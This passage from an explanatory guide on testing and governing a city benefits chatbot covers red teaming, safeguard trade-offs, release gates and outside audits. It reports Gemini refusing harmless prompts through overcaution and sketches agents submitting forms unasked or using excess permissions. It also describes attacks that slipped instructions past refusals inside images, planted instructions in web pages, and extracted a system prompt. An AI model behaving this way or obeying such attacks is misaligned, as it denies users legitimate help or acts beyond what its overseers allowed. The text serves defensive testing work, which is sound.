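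Microsoft accepted the extra blocking in step 5 because the possible harm was serious. This is a reasonable trade for an image generator, because someone who can't get a picture of a trampoline loses little, while even one sexualised image of a child is a grave harm.

However, the account gives almost no failure rates. Microsoft describes the failures as "a limited set" or "a small subset" without giving the number of prompts or images. Readers can't judge how often the model failed without safeguards, how much each safeguard helped, or how many harmless requests the stricter filter blocks. They also can't tell whether step 4 went well because of the new detectors or because the public prompts were easier than Microsoft's own.

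Microsoft also reports a human review of images from MAI-Image-2, which it launched in spring 2026 with the same basic safeguards. Reviewers checked more than 2,000 images from private benchmarking and found very few that were potentially harmful. Those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Even if none of the 2,000 was clearly harmful, the true rate could be about 0.15%, or 1,500 in every million images. That estimate also assumes that users will request similar images, but people trying to misuse the model will request different ones. Microsoft reports that the safeguards blocked all sexualised content involving children, but not how many times it tried to produce any.

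The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (September 2026) describes a successor that can edit existing images as well as create new ones. Tests that use only written prompts don't cover what the model does with an uploaded photograph, such as one of a classmate.

The city can use the same method and publish the numbers. Suppose the team puts 200 attacks and 500 ordinary questions to the assistant each time it adds a safeguard:

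| Version | Attacks that succeed, out of 200 | Ordinary questions refused, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60 | 2 |
| With system prompt and retrieval | 24 | 6 |
| With filters at the default setting | 9 | 11 |
| With filters at the strict setting | 6 | 40 |

The strict setting stops three more attacks than the default but also refuses 29 more ordinary questions, which would be about 290 more refusals a day. If those three attacks only produce a rude poem, the default setting is better. If they make the assistant tell other residents to send their rent to a stranger, the city should use the strict setting until it has a more precise fix.

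The team also needs to read the refused questions, because it can't tell from a refusal rate of 8% which questions were blocked. A violence filter may block a resident who writes, "I left because my husband hit me, can I still get help with the rent?" She may need the answer more urgently than almost anyone else.

### When a fairness safeguard misfires

In February 2024 Google had to pause its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people because of a measure it had added to make them fairer. The feature had launched about three weeks earlier. People had criticised other companies' image generators for showing mostly white people in professional jobs, so Google had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people. A picture of football players, for example, was meant to include more than one ethnicity.

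The adjustment also affected requests for which a range of people was inappropriate. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that Gemini inserted women or people of colour into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope, and sometimes declined to show white people at all. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the tuning had not allowed for cases that clearly should not show a range, and that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

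Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failures mostly on "not thorough testing" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*). Google hasn't published the tests it ran before the launch, but the feature would have scored well on a test that checked only whether general requests produced a range of people. The failures appeared in requests where the adjustment should have had no effect, and a team worried about bias might not think to test those.

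Google's chief executive promised better launch procedures, evaluations and red teaming. In April the company was standardising its launch requirements for AI features, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Google began to restore the generation of images of people in August 2024, starting with paying customers using English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red teaming, but gives no results from them.

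The benefits assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the team adds this line to the system prompt: "Treat all residents the same, whatever their age, sex or nationality." Pairs of questions that differ only in a name may now get matching answers, which would improve the fairness test results. But if the benefit has a different rate for pensioners, the assistant may ignore that rate and give a 70-year-old the wrong figure.

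For each safeguard, the team therefore needs a set of cases where the safeguard should act and a set of similar cases where it should not. Here the second set would contain questions about every rule that actually depends on age, sex or nationality. The team should run both sets before and after adding the safeguard. Otherwise, it might blame the model for mistakes caused by the team's own instruction.

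### What a red team does

Test sets contain only the problems that somebody has already thought of. To find others, organisations use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, as New York's auditors recommended. The name comes from military exercises, where red stood for the enemy. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes red teaming as unstructured testing for risks that standard evaluations might miss.

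An evaluation uses a fixed list of questions, so the team can compare this month's version with last month's. A red teamer chooses each question after reading the previous answer, and pursues whatever looks weak. Red teaming produces a list of failures with instructions for reproducing them. As with the officers' difficult cases, the city can't tell from ten failures in a week how often residents will encounter them.

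Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Drawing on this work, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a possible harm and working backwards to the ways it could happen. For the assistant, the harm might be that a resident loses their home after reading that an appeal is pointless. The cause could be an outdated page, a badly translated question, false text planted in a document, or a resident who has already given up and asks the assistant to agree.

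Their experience suggests that a city can do much of this testing without rare technical skills. Simple attacks often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, those that need advanced mathematics and full access to the model. For example, one image-reading model usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the instructions appeared inside a picture.

The red team also found weaknesses outside the model. A video-processing application contained an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A team that tested only the model, or looked only for new kinds of AI failure, would have missed the problem.

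Red teamers at Microsoft also play ordinary users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to give such a user harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract the same content. In one operation, the red teamers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a relative and someone who talked about self-harm. For a benefits service, this kind of test is probably more useful than another attack, since many people who ask about rent arrears are frightened.

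Tools can generate variations of an attack and run thousands of them. PyRIT, Microsoft's free tool for this, let the company's red team automate much of its testing, which had been fully manual. People still have to decide which harms matter and judge answers that require specialist knowledge. For two days of red teaming, the city might bring together a benefits officer, a Spanish-speaking tenants' adviser, a security tester and someone who has claimed the benefit. The adviser knows what desperate tenants ask, even if only the security tester knows how to attack software.

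Large companies do this on a much bigger scale. Microsoft's AI red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, which the company describes as a 1.5-fold increase. Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises that year. The two counts can't be compared directly, because neither company says how much work one operation or exercise involves. The counts also don't show how many failures the teams found or how many the developers fixed.

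Even 100 operations cover only a small share of the generative AI cases Microsoft's teams submit for review each year. The central red team concentrates on new technology and serious risks, so most product teams must do much of their own testing. Microsoft (2025) released a preview of an automated red teaming tool that its customers can also use. Such a tool is a reasonable start for a city, but few of its standard attacks will be about lodgers.

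### Turning a finding into a permanent test

At Microsoft, the red team finds risks and the product team fixes them. This lets the testers concentrate on testing, but a finding can get lost between the two teams. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming is only a performance unless the organisation tracks each problem, ranks it by risk, fixes it, and checks that the fix hasn't caused new problems.

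Suppose a tester at the city finds that the assistant agrees with residents who sound hopeless. When someone writes that they have lost the case and there is no point in appealing, the assistant sympathises and leaves out the appeal deadline. The team could deal with this finding as follows:

1. The tester records the exact conversation, the versions of the model, system prompt and documents, and how often the failure occurs. In this case it occurs in 6 of 20 attempts.
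2. A benefits officer rates how serious it is, and the team names someone to fix it.
3. The tester writes 30 variations, some in Spanish, some angry, and some that mention the appeal only in passing.
4. The officer adds 30 similar questions in which the assistant should not bring up appeals, such as one from a resident who has just won.
5. The developers change the system prompt. They work with half of the questions from steps 3 and 4, and the tester keeps the other half back.
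6. The team runs all 60 questions several times each and adds them to the tests for every later version.

The variations matter because developers can easily fix the response to one sentence without fixing the underlying problem. An instruction about the words "no point", for example, would pass if they tested only the original conversation. The similar questions in step 4 help catch a fix that goes too far, as Google's did. Running each question once isn't enough, because a fix that only lowers the failure rate from 30% to 10% would still pass a single run of the original conversation nine times out of ten.

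Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced RAMPART, a free tool that developers use to write attacks and harmless scenarios as repeatable tests. They can add permanent tests based on red team findings and past incidents, so a later change to the model or the documents is less likely to bring back an old failure unnoticed.

As a collection of old attacks grows, though, it becomes a poorer measure of how well the system resists new ones. Developers have already fixed the system against these specific attacks, so the share that succeed should fall whether or not the assistant has become harder to attack in new ways. Microsoft's own researchers have found significant problems with the validity of common red teaming metrics. The city should use its permanent tests to detect old faults and hire or borrow new testers to look for new ones.

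### Threat modelling for agents

If the city later lets the assistant fill in and submit forms, the team will need to look for problems before building that feature. It can do this with threat modelling, which involves drawing the parts of the system and the connections between them, then asking who could interfere at each connection and what would happen.

Agents make this harder because they choose their own steps and may act on what they remember. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's workshops on its threat modelling methods for agents. Four of the risks those methods cover could affect the city's form-filling assistant:

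| Risk | How it might happen |
|---|---|
| Misuse of a tool | A resident asks to see what the form would look like, and the assistant submits it |
| Excess permissions | The assistant uses a staff account, so it can open other households' claims |
| False memories | Someone on a shared library computer says that they have moved, and the assistant applies this to the next person |
| Interference between agents | A second agent rejects a payslip as unreadable, and the two agents keep sending it back and forth |

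The city can prevent the second problem almost completely by giving the assistant an account that can open only the claim of the resident who has logged in. To prevent the first, the city needs to have the resident approve the finished form, much as Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's office agent, asks users to approve sensitive actions. Better instructions to the model would help with both problems, but the city shouldn't rely on them to prevent either one.

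Google combined several such measures when it let Gemini carry out tasks in the Chrome browser. A separate model reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it if it doesn't match what the user wanted. The agent can work only with data related to its task, a classifier checks every page for hidden instructions, and the user must confirm purchases, social media posts and the use of passwords. The reviewing model can also make mistakes, so it makes sense to have the fixed limits and user confirmation as well.

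Testing an agent can do damage, because a successful attack may send a real email or submit a real claim. Google therefore built a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates the websites and attacks an agent might encounter. The city would need a copy of its claims system filled with invented households. If the copy is too simple, the agent will pass tests that it would fail on the real system, so staff should reproduce its slow pages, duplicate records and confusing error messages.

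### When is a red team finished?

Red teaming has no agreed scope or stopping point. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public cases, most from AI companies, and surveyed the research literature. The exercises differed in their aims, who did the testing, what access the testers had and what happened to the findings. In some, testers with limited time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only three of the six cases included public examples of the harmful behaviour testers found.

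Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures regulators without solving the problem. New York's one-page summary of its chatbot test offered similar reassurance.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teams attack finished models and ignore the organisations and people around them, when they should begin by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Microsoft's red team partly agrees, since it recommends attacking whole applications. But it would be odd to expect the people who attack the assistant in its fourth month to reconsider whether the city should have hired more phone staff. The impact assessment is a better place to raise that question, as long as someone has the job of arguing against the project.

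Feffer and colleagues address the problem of scope with a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the organisation should write down which version it is testing, which failures it is looking for and how much risk it could accept. Afterwards, it should report the time and money spent, who will fix each problem and how it will check that the fix works. The list helps a reader see what an exercise left out, though it doesn't make two exercises comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a standard way to describe each finding, but acknowledge that how far to standardise red teaming is still an open question.

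They also argue that security work can never be complete. They aim instead to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, through repeated rounds of attacking and fixing. This is sensible advice about criminals, who give up when an attack becomes too expensive, but it helps less with a frightened resident who causes a failure by accident, because that resident isn't weighing costs.

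The city still has to decide when to stop testing and release the assistant. One way to estimate what remains is to have two groups test it separately, then compare their lists. Suppose the first group finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second group found half of the first group's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, there are about 20 in total:

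estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The groups have found 16 different problems between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that every problem is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Both groups tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. So 4 is closer to a minimum, and the remaining problems are probably the hardest to find.

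The city could set the hours and the list of harms in advance, require some time on every harm, and keep testing until a new group of testers finds no new serious problem. That still wouldn't prove the assistant is safe, and the head of housing shouldn't approve the release just because it was red teamed. The useful evidence is the list of what the testers tried and found, what the developers fixed, and which problems the city has decided to accept.

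## Automatic checks in the software pipeline

By now the city has a scoring guide, pass marks, a collection of old attacks and 60 questions about appeals. Staff should use these to test the assistant whenever it changes, but if they have to remember to do it, they will eventually skip the tests for a change that looks too small to matter, such as a one-line edit to the system prompt. Software companies had the same problem with ordinary programs and mostly solved it by having a computer run the tests after every change.

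### How a change reaches the public

A software team keeps an application's files in a shared store called a repository, which records who changed what and when. The assistant's repository would hold its code, system prompt, filter settings and tests. A developer edits a private copy of these files, then proposes merging the changes into the main version.

With continuous integration, tests run automatically on each proposed edit, and the developer can't merge it until they pass. Teams used to work separately for weeks and combine their work near the end, when a fault could have come from any of hundreds of edits. Testing each edit separately makes the cause much easier to find. With continuous delivery, software also installs the merged version on a private copy of the service, tests it again there and keeps it ready for release. Developers call the whole sequence a pipeline. Some companies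 let the pipeline release new versions without human approval, but the city would be wise to leave that last step to a person.

### How a written rule becomes code

Once the tests produce scores, something has to compare them with the pass marks and stop a bad release. Organisations used to enforce such policies by hand or put them deep in an application's code, where few people could check them. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, policy as code, in which an organisation writes each policy as a short rule in a separate file. A program called a policy engine checks the facts about a proposed change against the rules and returns a result such as "allow", "warn" or "deny". In the paper's example, an organisation wants every server it rents to carry a label for its auditors, so the rule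 searches the plan for new servers and reports any without the label.

The city's requirement on Spanish answers might look like this in Rego, the language of a free policy engine called Open Policy Agent:

```
package release

deny contains message if {
    not input.spanish.score >= 0.95
    message := "No Spanish score of at least 95%"
}
```

The engine blocks the release and shows the message unless there is a Spanish score of at least 95%. It therefore also blocks the release if the Spanish test crashes and produces no score, which engineers call failing closed. A developer might more naturally have written the condition as "the score is below 0.95", but after a crash there would be no score to compare, so the condition would not hold and the release would go ahead.

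The rule has two other weaknesses. First, last month's score would satisfy it, so the city needs a second rule to confirm that the score belongs to this version. The usual method is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Second, a developer who can edit the rule can lower the pass mark from 0.95 to 0.90, so the repository should require the head of housing's approval for any edit to the pass marks.

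### One edit from proposal to release

The assistant sympathised with residents who had given up but left out the appeal deadline. Suppose a developer tries to fix this by adding a line to the system prompt: "Always explain how to appeal and give the deadline."

1. The repository shows the old and new prompts side by side, and a colleague reads the difference.
2. Quick checks take a few seconds. They confirm that the prompt still contains its required instructions, that the settings name an exact model version, and that the assistant's account still can't open residents' files.
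3. The pipeline builds a private copy of the assistant with the new prompt. The model and documents are the same as in the live version, so a large change in the scores probably comes from the prompt.
4. The pipeline runs the 60 appeal questions five times each, then the questions in Spanish and misspelt English, the saved attacks and a sample of ordinary questions.
5. The policy engine compares the scores with the pass marks. The assistant now gives the deadline whenever it should, but it also brings up appeals in 12 of the 30 questions where it shouldn't, including to a resident who has just won. The engine returns "deny".
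6. The developer changes the line to "If the city has decided against the resident, explain how to appeal and give the deadline." The pipeline starts again.
7. This version passes. The pipeline saves the scores with the hashes of the prompt and documents, and a housing officer approves the release. The old prompt stays in the repository, so staff can restore it within minutes.

Without the pipeline, the developer would probably have tried a few questions from hopeless residents, seen that every answer included the deadline, and released the first version.

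### What such gates have caught

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) documents a gate like this in detail. The gate tested a company's internal marketing assistant after every merge for four weeks, using between 13 and 133 test conversations. A version had to complete at least 80% of its tasks, pass 95% of the safety tests and cite a source in 80% of the answers that needed one. It also had to keep track of earlier messages and answer quickly enough. If a version narrowly missed a pass mark, the gate held it for people to examine. If any result fell below 70% of its pass mark, the gate rejected the version.

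The gate ran 38 times and rejected two versions, both at the start, because they cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. Both would have passed the ordinary software tests. The other 36 runs passed, and none fell in the range for human review. These results are evidence that a gate can catch a gross fault, but not that it can handle borderline cases, where a team most needs help.

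Two people also judged 60 of the test answers without seeing the gate's results. Their agreement with the gate was poor (kappas of 0.17 and 0). Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the gate rejected some answers for being slow, which nobody can tell from reading them. However, a model judge rejected 9 of the 40 answers the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features.

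Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, tested another gate by removing key safety rules from a system prompt. The share of replies that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one collection of customer support requests and 93 on another, and the gate blocked the release. This was an easy test. The edit about appeals is more typical of a developer's work because it improves some answers and spoils others. The city should still copy one feature of this gate, which is that a policy violation, such as asking a customer for a password, blocks the release whatever the overall score. In a weighted average, an assistant's speed and low cost could offset such a violation.

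### How strict to make the gate

A language model's answers can vary even with settings that should produce the same answer every time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business agents, therefore requires three to five runs of each test case and counts the case as passed only if every run succeeds. If the fault with appeals appears in 30% of attempts, the chance that five runs all miss it is only 17%. All safety cases must pass, and nobody may drop a failing case to make a version pass.

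The same strictness also blocks good versions. The 60 appeal questions, run five times each, make 300 attempts. If the assistant fails one attempt in 200 at random, it will pass all 300 only 22% of the time. A developer who believes the failure was bad luck will want to rerun the check, and three tries give a 53% chance of at least one clean result. The pipeline should therefore record every attempt, and the team should decide beforehand what a single failure means. An officer could read one answer with a missing deadline and decide whether it matters, but an answer that reveals another resident's details should block the release even if the failure never recurs.

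Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculated what it costs to require a pass on every test. The example has 100 bad candidates for each good one. Each test passes a bad candidate 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. If the tests make their mistakes independently, eight of them are enough to make a candidate that passes them all 99% likely to be good, and they let through 66% of the good candidates. If the same candidates tend to fool several tests, many more tests are necessary:

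| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

These are calculations from a model, not measurements, and a developer fixing one prompt won't produce 100 bad versions for each good one. But the city's tests are probably correlated. If one judge scores 40 questions about lodgers, it may make the same mistake 40 times. The team would learn more from adding a different kind of check, such as comparing every payment rate in an answer with the official table, than from adding another 40 questions.

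Model judges can also give different answers to the same request. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers repeated 100 requests to a model judge at least a day later, and it gave the same full ranking for only 78 of them. In a later comparison, agreement was about 80% both within a day and between days, so most of the variation came from the judge's ordinary randomness. A gate that relies on such a judge can pass an assistant on Monday and block it on Tuesday when nothing has changed. This is another reason to base the accuracy pass mark on officers' labels, even though the pipeline then has to wait for them.

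### Governance-as-Code

The rules so far come from the city itself. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, use the same method to check whether a generative AI system meets the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 8 to 15. They wrote 43 criteria that a system either passes or fails, and grouped them into six modules:

| Module | Criteria | What it checks | When |
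|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | Where the data came from, and which version of the documents the system uses | Before deployment |
| Risk registry | 8 | Whether changes have led to a new risk assessment | Before deployment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | Whether the system resists enough attacks | At the deployment gate |
| Output monitoring | 5 | Biased framing, and the marking of AI output | At the deployment gate |
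| Oversight hooks | 7 | Which actions a person must approve, and how many outputs staff review | In operation |
| Audit logging | 7 | Whether the records are complete and secure | In operation |

Each check produces a record linked to the relevant article of the Act. The risk registry compares hashes to detect changes to the documents, even when the model stays the same. Depending on how serious a change is, the rules require automatic tests within four hours, a human review within 48 hours, or a complete reassessment.

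The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't give a number. Paul and Nandy calculate a pass mark from three numbers that the organisation must state and justify:

pass mark = the greater of (floor) and (documented baseline − tolerated loss)

The baseline is the level the provider claims in its technical documentation. The floor comes from a published benchmark or an official standard. If the provider claims that its assistant resists 95% of attacks, the city tolerates a loss of 3 percentage points, and the floor is 90%, then the pass mark is 92%, because 95% minus the tolerated loss is above the floor. If the provider had claimed 91%, subtracting the loss would give 88%, so the pass mark would be the floor of 90%.

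The formula states the margin explicitly, so an auditor who thinks 3 points is too generous can object to that number. But it also gives providers a reason to claim less, since documenting 93% instead of 95% lowers the pass mark to 90%. The pass mark can also fall over time. If a version scores 92% and the team records that as the new baseline, the next version needs only 90%. The city should keep the original baseline unless someone outside the team approves a lower one.

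The floor is also hard to find. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the EU had published only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. For now, the city would have to choose its own floor. It would also need to test with enough attacks, because the formula doesn't account for chance. An assistant that resists only 90% of attacks on average would still score at least 92% in about one in five tests of 200 attacks.

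### Eight measures of biased framing

A biased answer can contain only correct facts. An assistant might encourage one resident to apply and warn another about the paperwork, for example. Because a program can't detect "bias" directly, Paul and Nandy replace it with eight features that a program can calculate for each answer:

- how positive or negative the advice sounds
- the balance between words about caution and words about opportunity
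- how often the answer hedges, with words such as "may"
- how many direct instructions it gives
- the school grade a reader would need to understand it
- how many claims it makes for its length
- how often it adds a disclaimer or refuses
- how many exact figures it offers

Like the city's paired questions, the test changes only one detail about the person, such as age, income, nationality or implied gender. After many such questions, a statistical test checks whether each feature differs between groups by more than chance would explain. With eight tests at the usual 5% level, a fair system would have up to a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, so Paul and Nandy apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence. The smallest of the eight p-values must be below 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006, to count as significant. The system passes if no feature shows a significant difference.

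This is a clever way to examine thousands of answers, but the pass rule has a serious flaw. A small test rarely finds a statistically significant difference, so a team can improve its chance of passing by asking fewer questions. A very large test can fail a system over a difference that no reader would notice. The city should set both the number of questions and the largest difference it will accept, as Microsoft's 2022 Standard asked its teams to do for quality of service.

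The city would also have to leave income out of the test, because income should change the answer. None of the eight features measures whether an answer is true. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their measures will miss some kinds of bias.

### The results, and how far to trust them

Paul and Nandy tried their framework on a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field. It answered 12,000 questions a day from 84,000 documents. A team of lawyers and engineers had found eight problems by hand, and the framework found the same eight:

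1. The company had updated the documents without reassessing the chatbot. Over three updates in six weeks, its error rate on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.
2. The system didn't record the setting that controls how random its answers are.
3. Staff reviewed only 50 answers a day.
4. Nobody had tested the chatbot with attacks. When the researchers tried 200, 23% extracted the system prompt and 8% produced advice that the chatbot was supposed to withhold.
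5. A third of the 42,000 examples used for extra training had no documented source.
6. Nobody had tested for bias. Three of the eight framing features differed between groups.
7. The list of risks left out an ability that the model had gained from its extra training.
8. Developers had edited the prompt three times without a compliance review.

The framework also matched all four findings of a manual audit of a system that wrote marketing text. Checking the chatbot with the framework took 18 hours of labour instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged, so automation mainly saved them the work of collecting evidence.

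The first finding is the best argument for automatic checks. The company audited the chatbot by hand every quarter, but the error rate more than doubled in six weeks. Comparing hashes would have revealed the first document update immediately. That could have triggered a run of the 500 questions that showed the answers had got worse, which hashes alone can't show.

The perfect match with the manual audits is weaker evidence. Paul and Nandy tested only two systems and chose the criteria themselves. They don't report whether they wrote the criteria before or after seeing the auditors' findings. All eight chatbot findings concern something the company had failed to do or record, which is the easiest kind of problem to find with a checklist. The comparison doesn't show whether the framework would detect subtly bad advice that an experienced adviser would recognise. The 18 hours also don't seem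 to include the time spent writing the criteria and connecting them to the chatbot, although a company could spread that time over many audits.

The paper also gives an outdated start date for the high-risk duties, 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 for systems like this chatbot. Paul and Nandy describe three of their findings across the two systems as serious enough to bring penalties, but two of those concern high-risk duties and can't lead to a fine before December 2027.

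The third finding, about staff reviewing 50 answers a day, also needs correcting. Paul and Nandy's rule flagged this sample, 0.4% of all answers, as far too small to detect "a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence". This most naturally means that if 5% of answers are bad, staff should have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for *n* answers reviewed, which is 92% at 50 answers and reaches 95% at 59, so the company was only nine answers short. The percentage of answers reviewed hardly matters, because 59 would be enough even for a chatbot that gave a million answers a day.

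Perhaps Paul and Nandy meant that staff should be able to estimate the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points. That could take up to 385 answers, or eight days of sampling. The main weakness of the daily sample is that staff can learn very little from one bad answer. They would see at least one error on about 80% of days at the original error rate of 3.2%, and on about 97% of days at 7.1%. They could notice the deterioration only by adding up the errors over several weeks.

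### How little anyone has tried in production

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, November 2026) reviews 44 studies on turning responsible AI principles into working parts of a pipeline, selected from 2,590 search records. Several describe gates that fail closed, and one adjusts the checks to the product's risk level. But many offer only a design or a prototype, and few report long use in a real service. The reviewers often disagreed about which studies to include (kappa was 0.28 for the full-text review), so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

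Public code repositories provide similar evidence. In one of the 44 studies, researchers examined 85 projects that used software for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers regularly logged technical results, such as training scores, but rarely logged fairness or privacy measures. Foalem and colleagues found 399 active public projects that used policy as code, and only about 1% of them concerned the operation of machine learning systems. Companies may do more of this in private, where researchers can't count it.

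Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, published in July, shows how far a design can run ahead of its use. SAGE is a plan for controlling AI systems that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Each version has a signed list of release conditions, and the version may run only while all of them hold:

- the signatures are valid and the approval hasn't expired
- no serious finding remains open
- access controls, monitoring, a way to restore an earlier version, a security review and independent approval are all in place
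- every measured risk is within its limit

Any significant change to the model, prompt or tools cancels the approval. Eslamimehr proves that making a condition worse can never turn a refusal into an approval. This useful property holds for any list in which every condition must be met, but not for a weighted score. Requiring new signatures from two independent approvers each time would be excessive for a city that edits its prompt every week. The city could require them only for changes to the model or the assistant's permissions, and let an officer approve the rest.

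Nobody has shown that SAGE works in a real service. Its signing, review and rollback services exist only as specifications. The paper's experiment instead compared answers from ten models, and the models used as judges completed only 449 of 1,588 attempted judgments. A gate that blocks releases when its checks can't be completed would have blocked every version until someone repaired the judges. Eslamimehr acknowledges these limits and concludes that "no benchmark certifies deployment".

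### Which requirements code can check

Software is good at checking facts about files, settings and permissions. It can also compare a score with a pass mark, but people have to choose the pass mark and decide what a correct answer is. Most of the city's requirements need both:

| Requirement | What code can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish answers are as correct as English ones | This exact version scored at least 95% | Whether the approved answers are right, and the questions resemble residents' own |
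| The assistant can't open residents' files | Its account has no permission to open them | Whether a new feature would justify giving it access |
| The impact assessment is up to date | Someone signed it after the latest new feature | Whether it covers the harms that matter |
| The product has the right risk level | The form agrees with the system's permissions | Whether an explanation could stop someone from applying |
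| Residents can reach an officer within one working day | Phone records show how long people waited | How many officers the city should pay for |

Paul and Nandy also leave people to handle a system's legal classification, quality management, and formal assessment and registration. Nirujan and colleagues call the difficulty of turning broad principles into software rules the "policy-to-code gap" and point out that two people may translate the same principle differently.

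Automation can make this worse by checking something easier than what people need to know. The city wants to know whether the impact assessment covers the right harms, but the pipeline can check only whether somebody signed it. If the screen shows a green tick beside "impact assessment", a busy manager may assume that someone has confirmed it covers the right harms. The label should describe what the software checked, for example "assessment signed on 3 March".

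The rules and test answers also become outdated. When the city changes its policy on lodgers, an officer has to update the approved answers in the tests as well as the public documents. Otherwise the gate will block an assistant that gives the new rule and pass one that still gives the old rule.

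## Testing and certification by outsiders

The city's pipeline compares the assistant's answers with ones approved by the city's own officers. If the officers have misread the rule on lodgers, the assistant can repeat their mistake and still score perfectly. An outside tester might notice the mistake. Outsiders also have less to gain from a launch, which matters to a tenants' group that doesn't trust the city to test its own assistant.

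*Resaro's Bias Audit*, a case study on the British government's website, covers a government agency's tool for writing testimonials. Social scientists had already found gender bias in letters of recommendation. Before releasing the tool, the agency wanted an independent check on a larger scale than its own team might have managed. Resaro, an AI testing company, measured whether a person's gender or race changed the tone or formality of the text.

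Outsiders can check three different things, and only a product test involves putting questions to the assistant:

| Kind of check | What the outsider examines | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Product test | One version of the assistant | That version did well on those questions |
| Audit of processes | How the city manages its AI work, including roles, risk assessments and records | The city has suitable procedures and follows them |
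| Accreditation of testers | A testing firm's skills, methods and finances | The firm can carry out certain kinds of test |

### Singapore's pilot

IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the Starter Kit, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They wanted to learn how outside firms could test applications already in use. By May, 17 organisations with generative AI applications were working with 16 specialist testing firms. Some pairs had found each other, and the foundation matched the rest. About half the organisations were in Singapore, and the others were in eight places from Canada to Taiwan.

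Each application had to be live or intended for release, and the testers had to examine the whole application, not only its model. Twelve of the 17 applications, including a coding assistant and a tool that drafts emails to bank clients, were for staff. The other five had outside users, as the benefits assistant will.

Most deployers worried about inaccurate answers. The next most common concerns were breaches of their industry's rules and harmful content. The specific risks depended heavily on the application. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered, while a Malaysian company worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. Testers therefore seldom used standard benchmarks, except to look for harmful content.

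In 13 of the 17 cases, the testers had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. For a road safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the same document that the chatbot searches. This method can produce thousands of questions with little effort, but they are likely to share the document's vocabulary, unlike a message from a resident who writes "my son moved back in".

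Confidentiality rules kept some testers from accessing data, system prompts or even the application itself. Others couldn't see what happened between the question and the answer. Deciding what to test also took so long that most testers had time for only a few hundred test cases.

Even familiar measures turned out to be ambiguous. A "faithfulness" score may count claims that the source passages support, or claims that they don't contradict. If the benefits assistant invents a 60-day grace period for reporting a new lodger, and the passages don't mention grace periods, the answer would fail on the first definition and pass on the second.

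The AI Verify Foundation recommended choosing the risks that matter for the particular use, expecting to create test data, examining the steps inside the application, and checking model judges against people. Changi General Hospital's application, which summarises medical reports and recommends when a patient should have another examination, shows why the inside steps matter. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with a specialist's version. It then added a check on the facts the model had extracted from the reports, and another that put those facts through the decision tree in the official medical guideline. A wrong number of polyps could invalidate an otherwise good summary, and the extra checks, which used ordinary scripts instead of a model judge, help to locate such an error. If the city builds its eligibility version, the existing benefits calculator could be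 used in the same way as the decision tree.

The pilot is good evidence of how outside testing works in practice, but not of how well the applications performed. IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for the test results, so the public doesn't know how many applications did badly.

### An airline's search assistant

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a separate exercise with IMDA and Singapore Airlines. The assistant on the airline's public website answers travellers' questions from the airline's own documents, much as the benefits assistant will.

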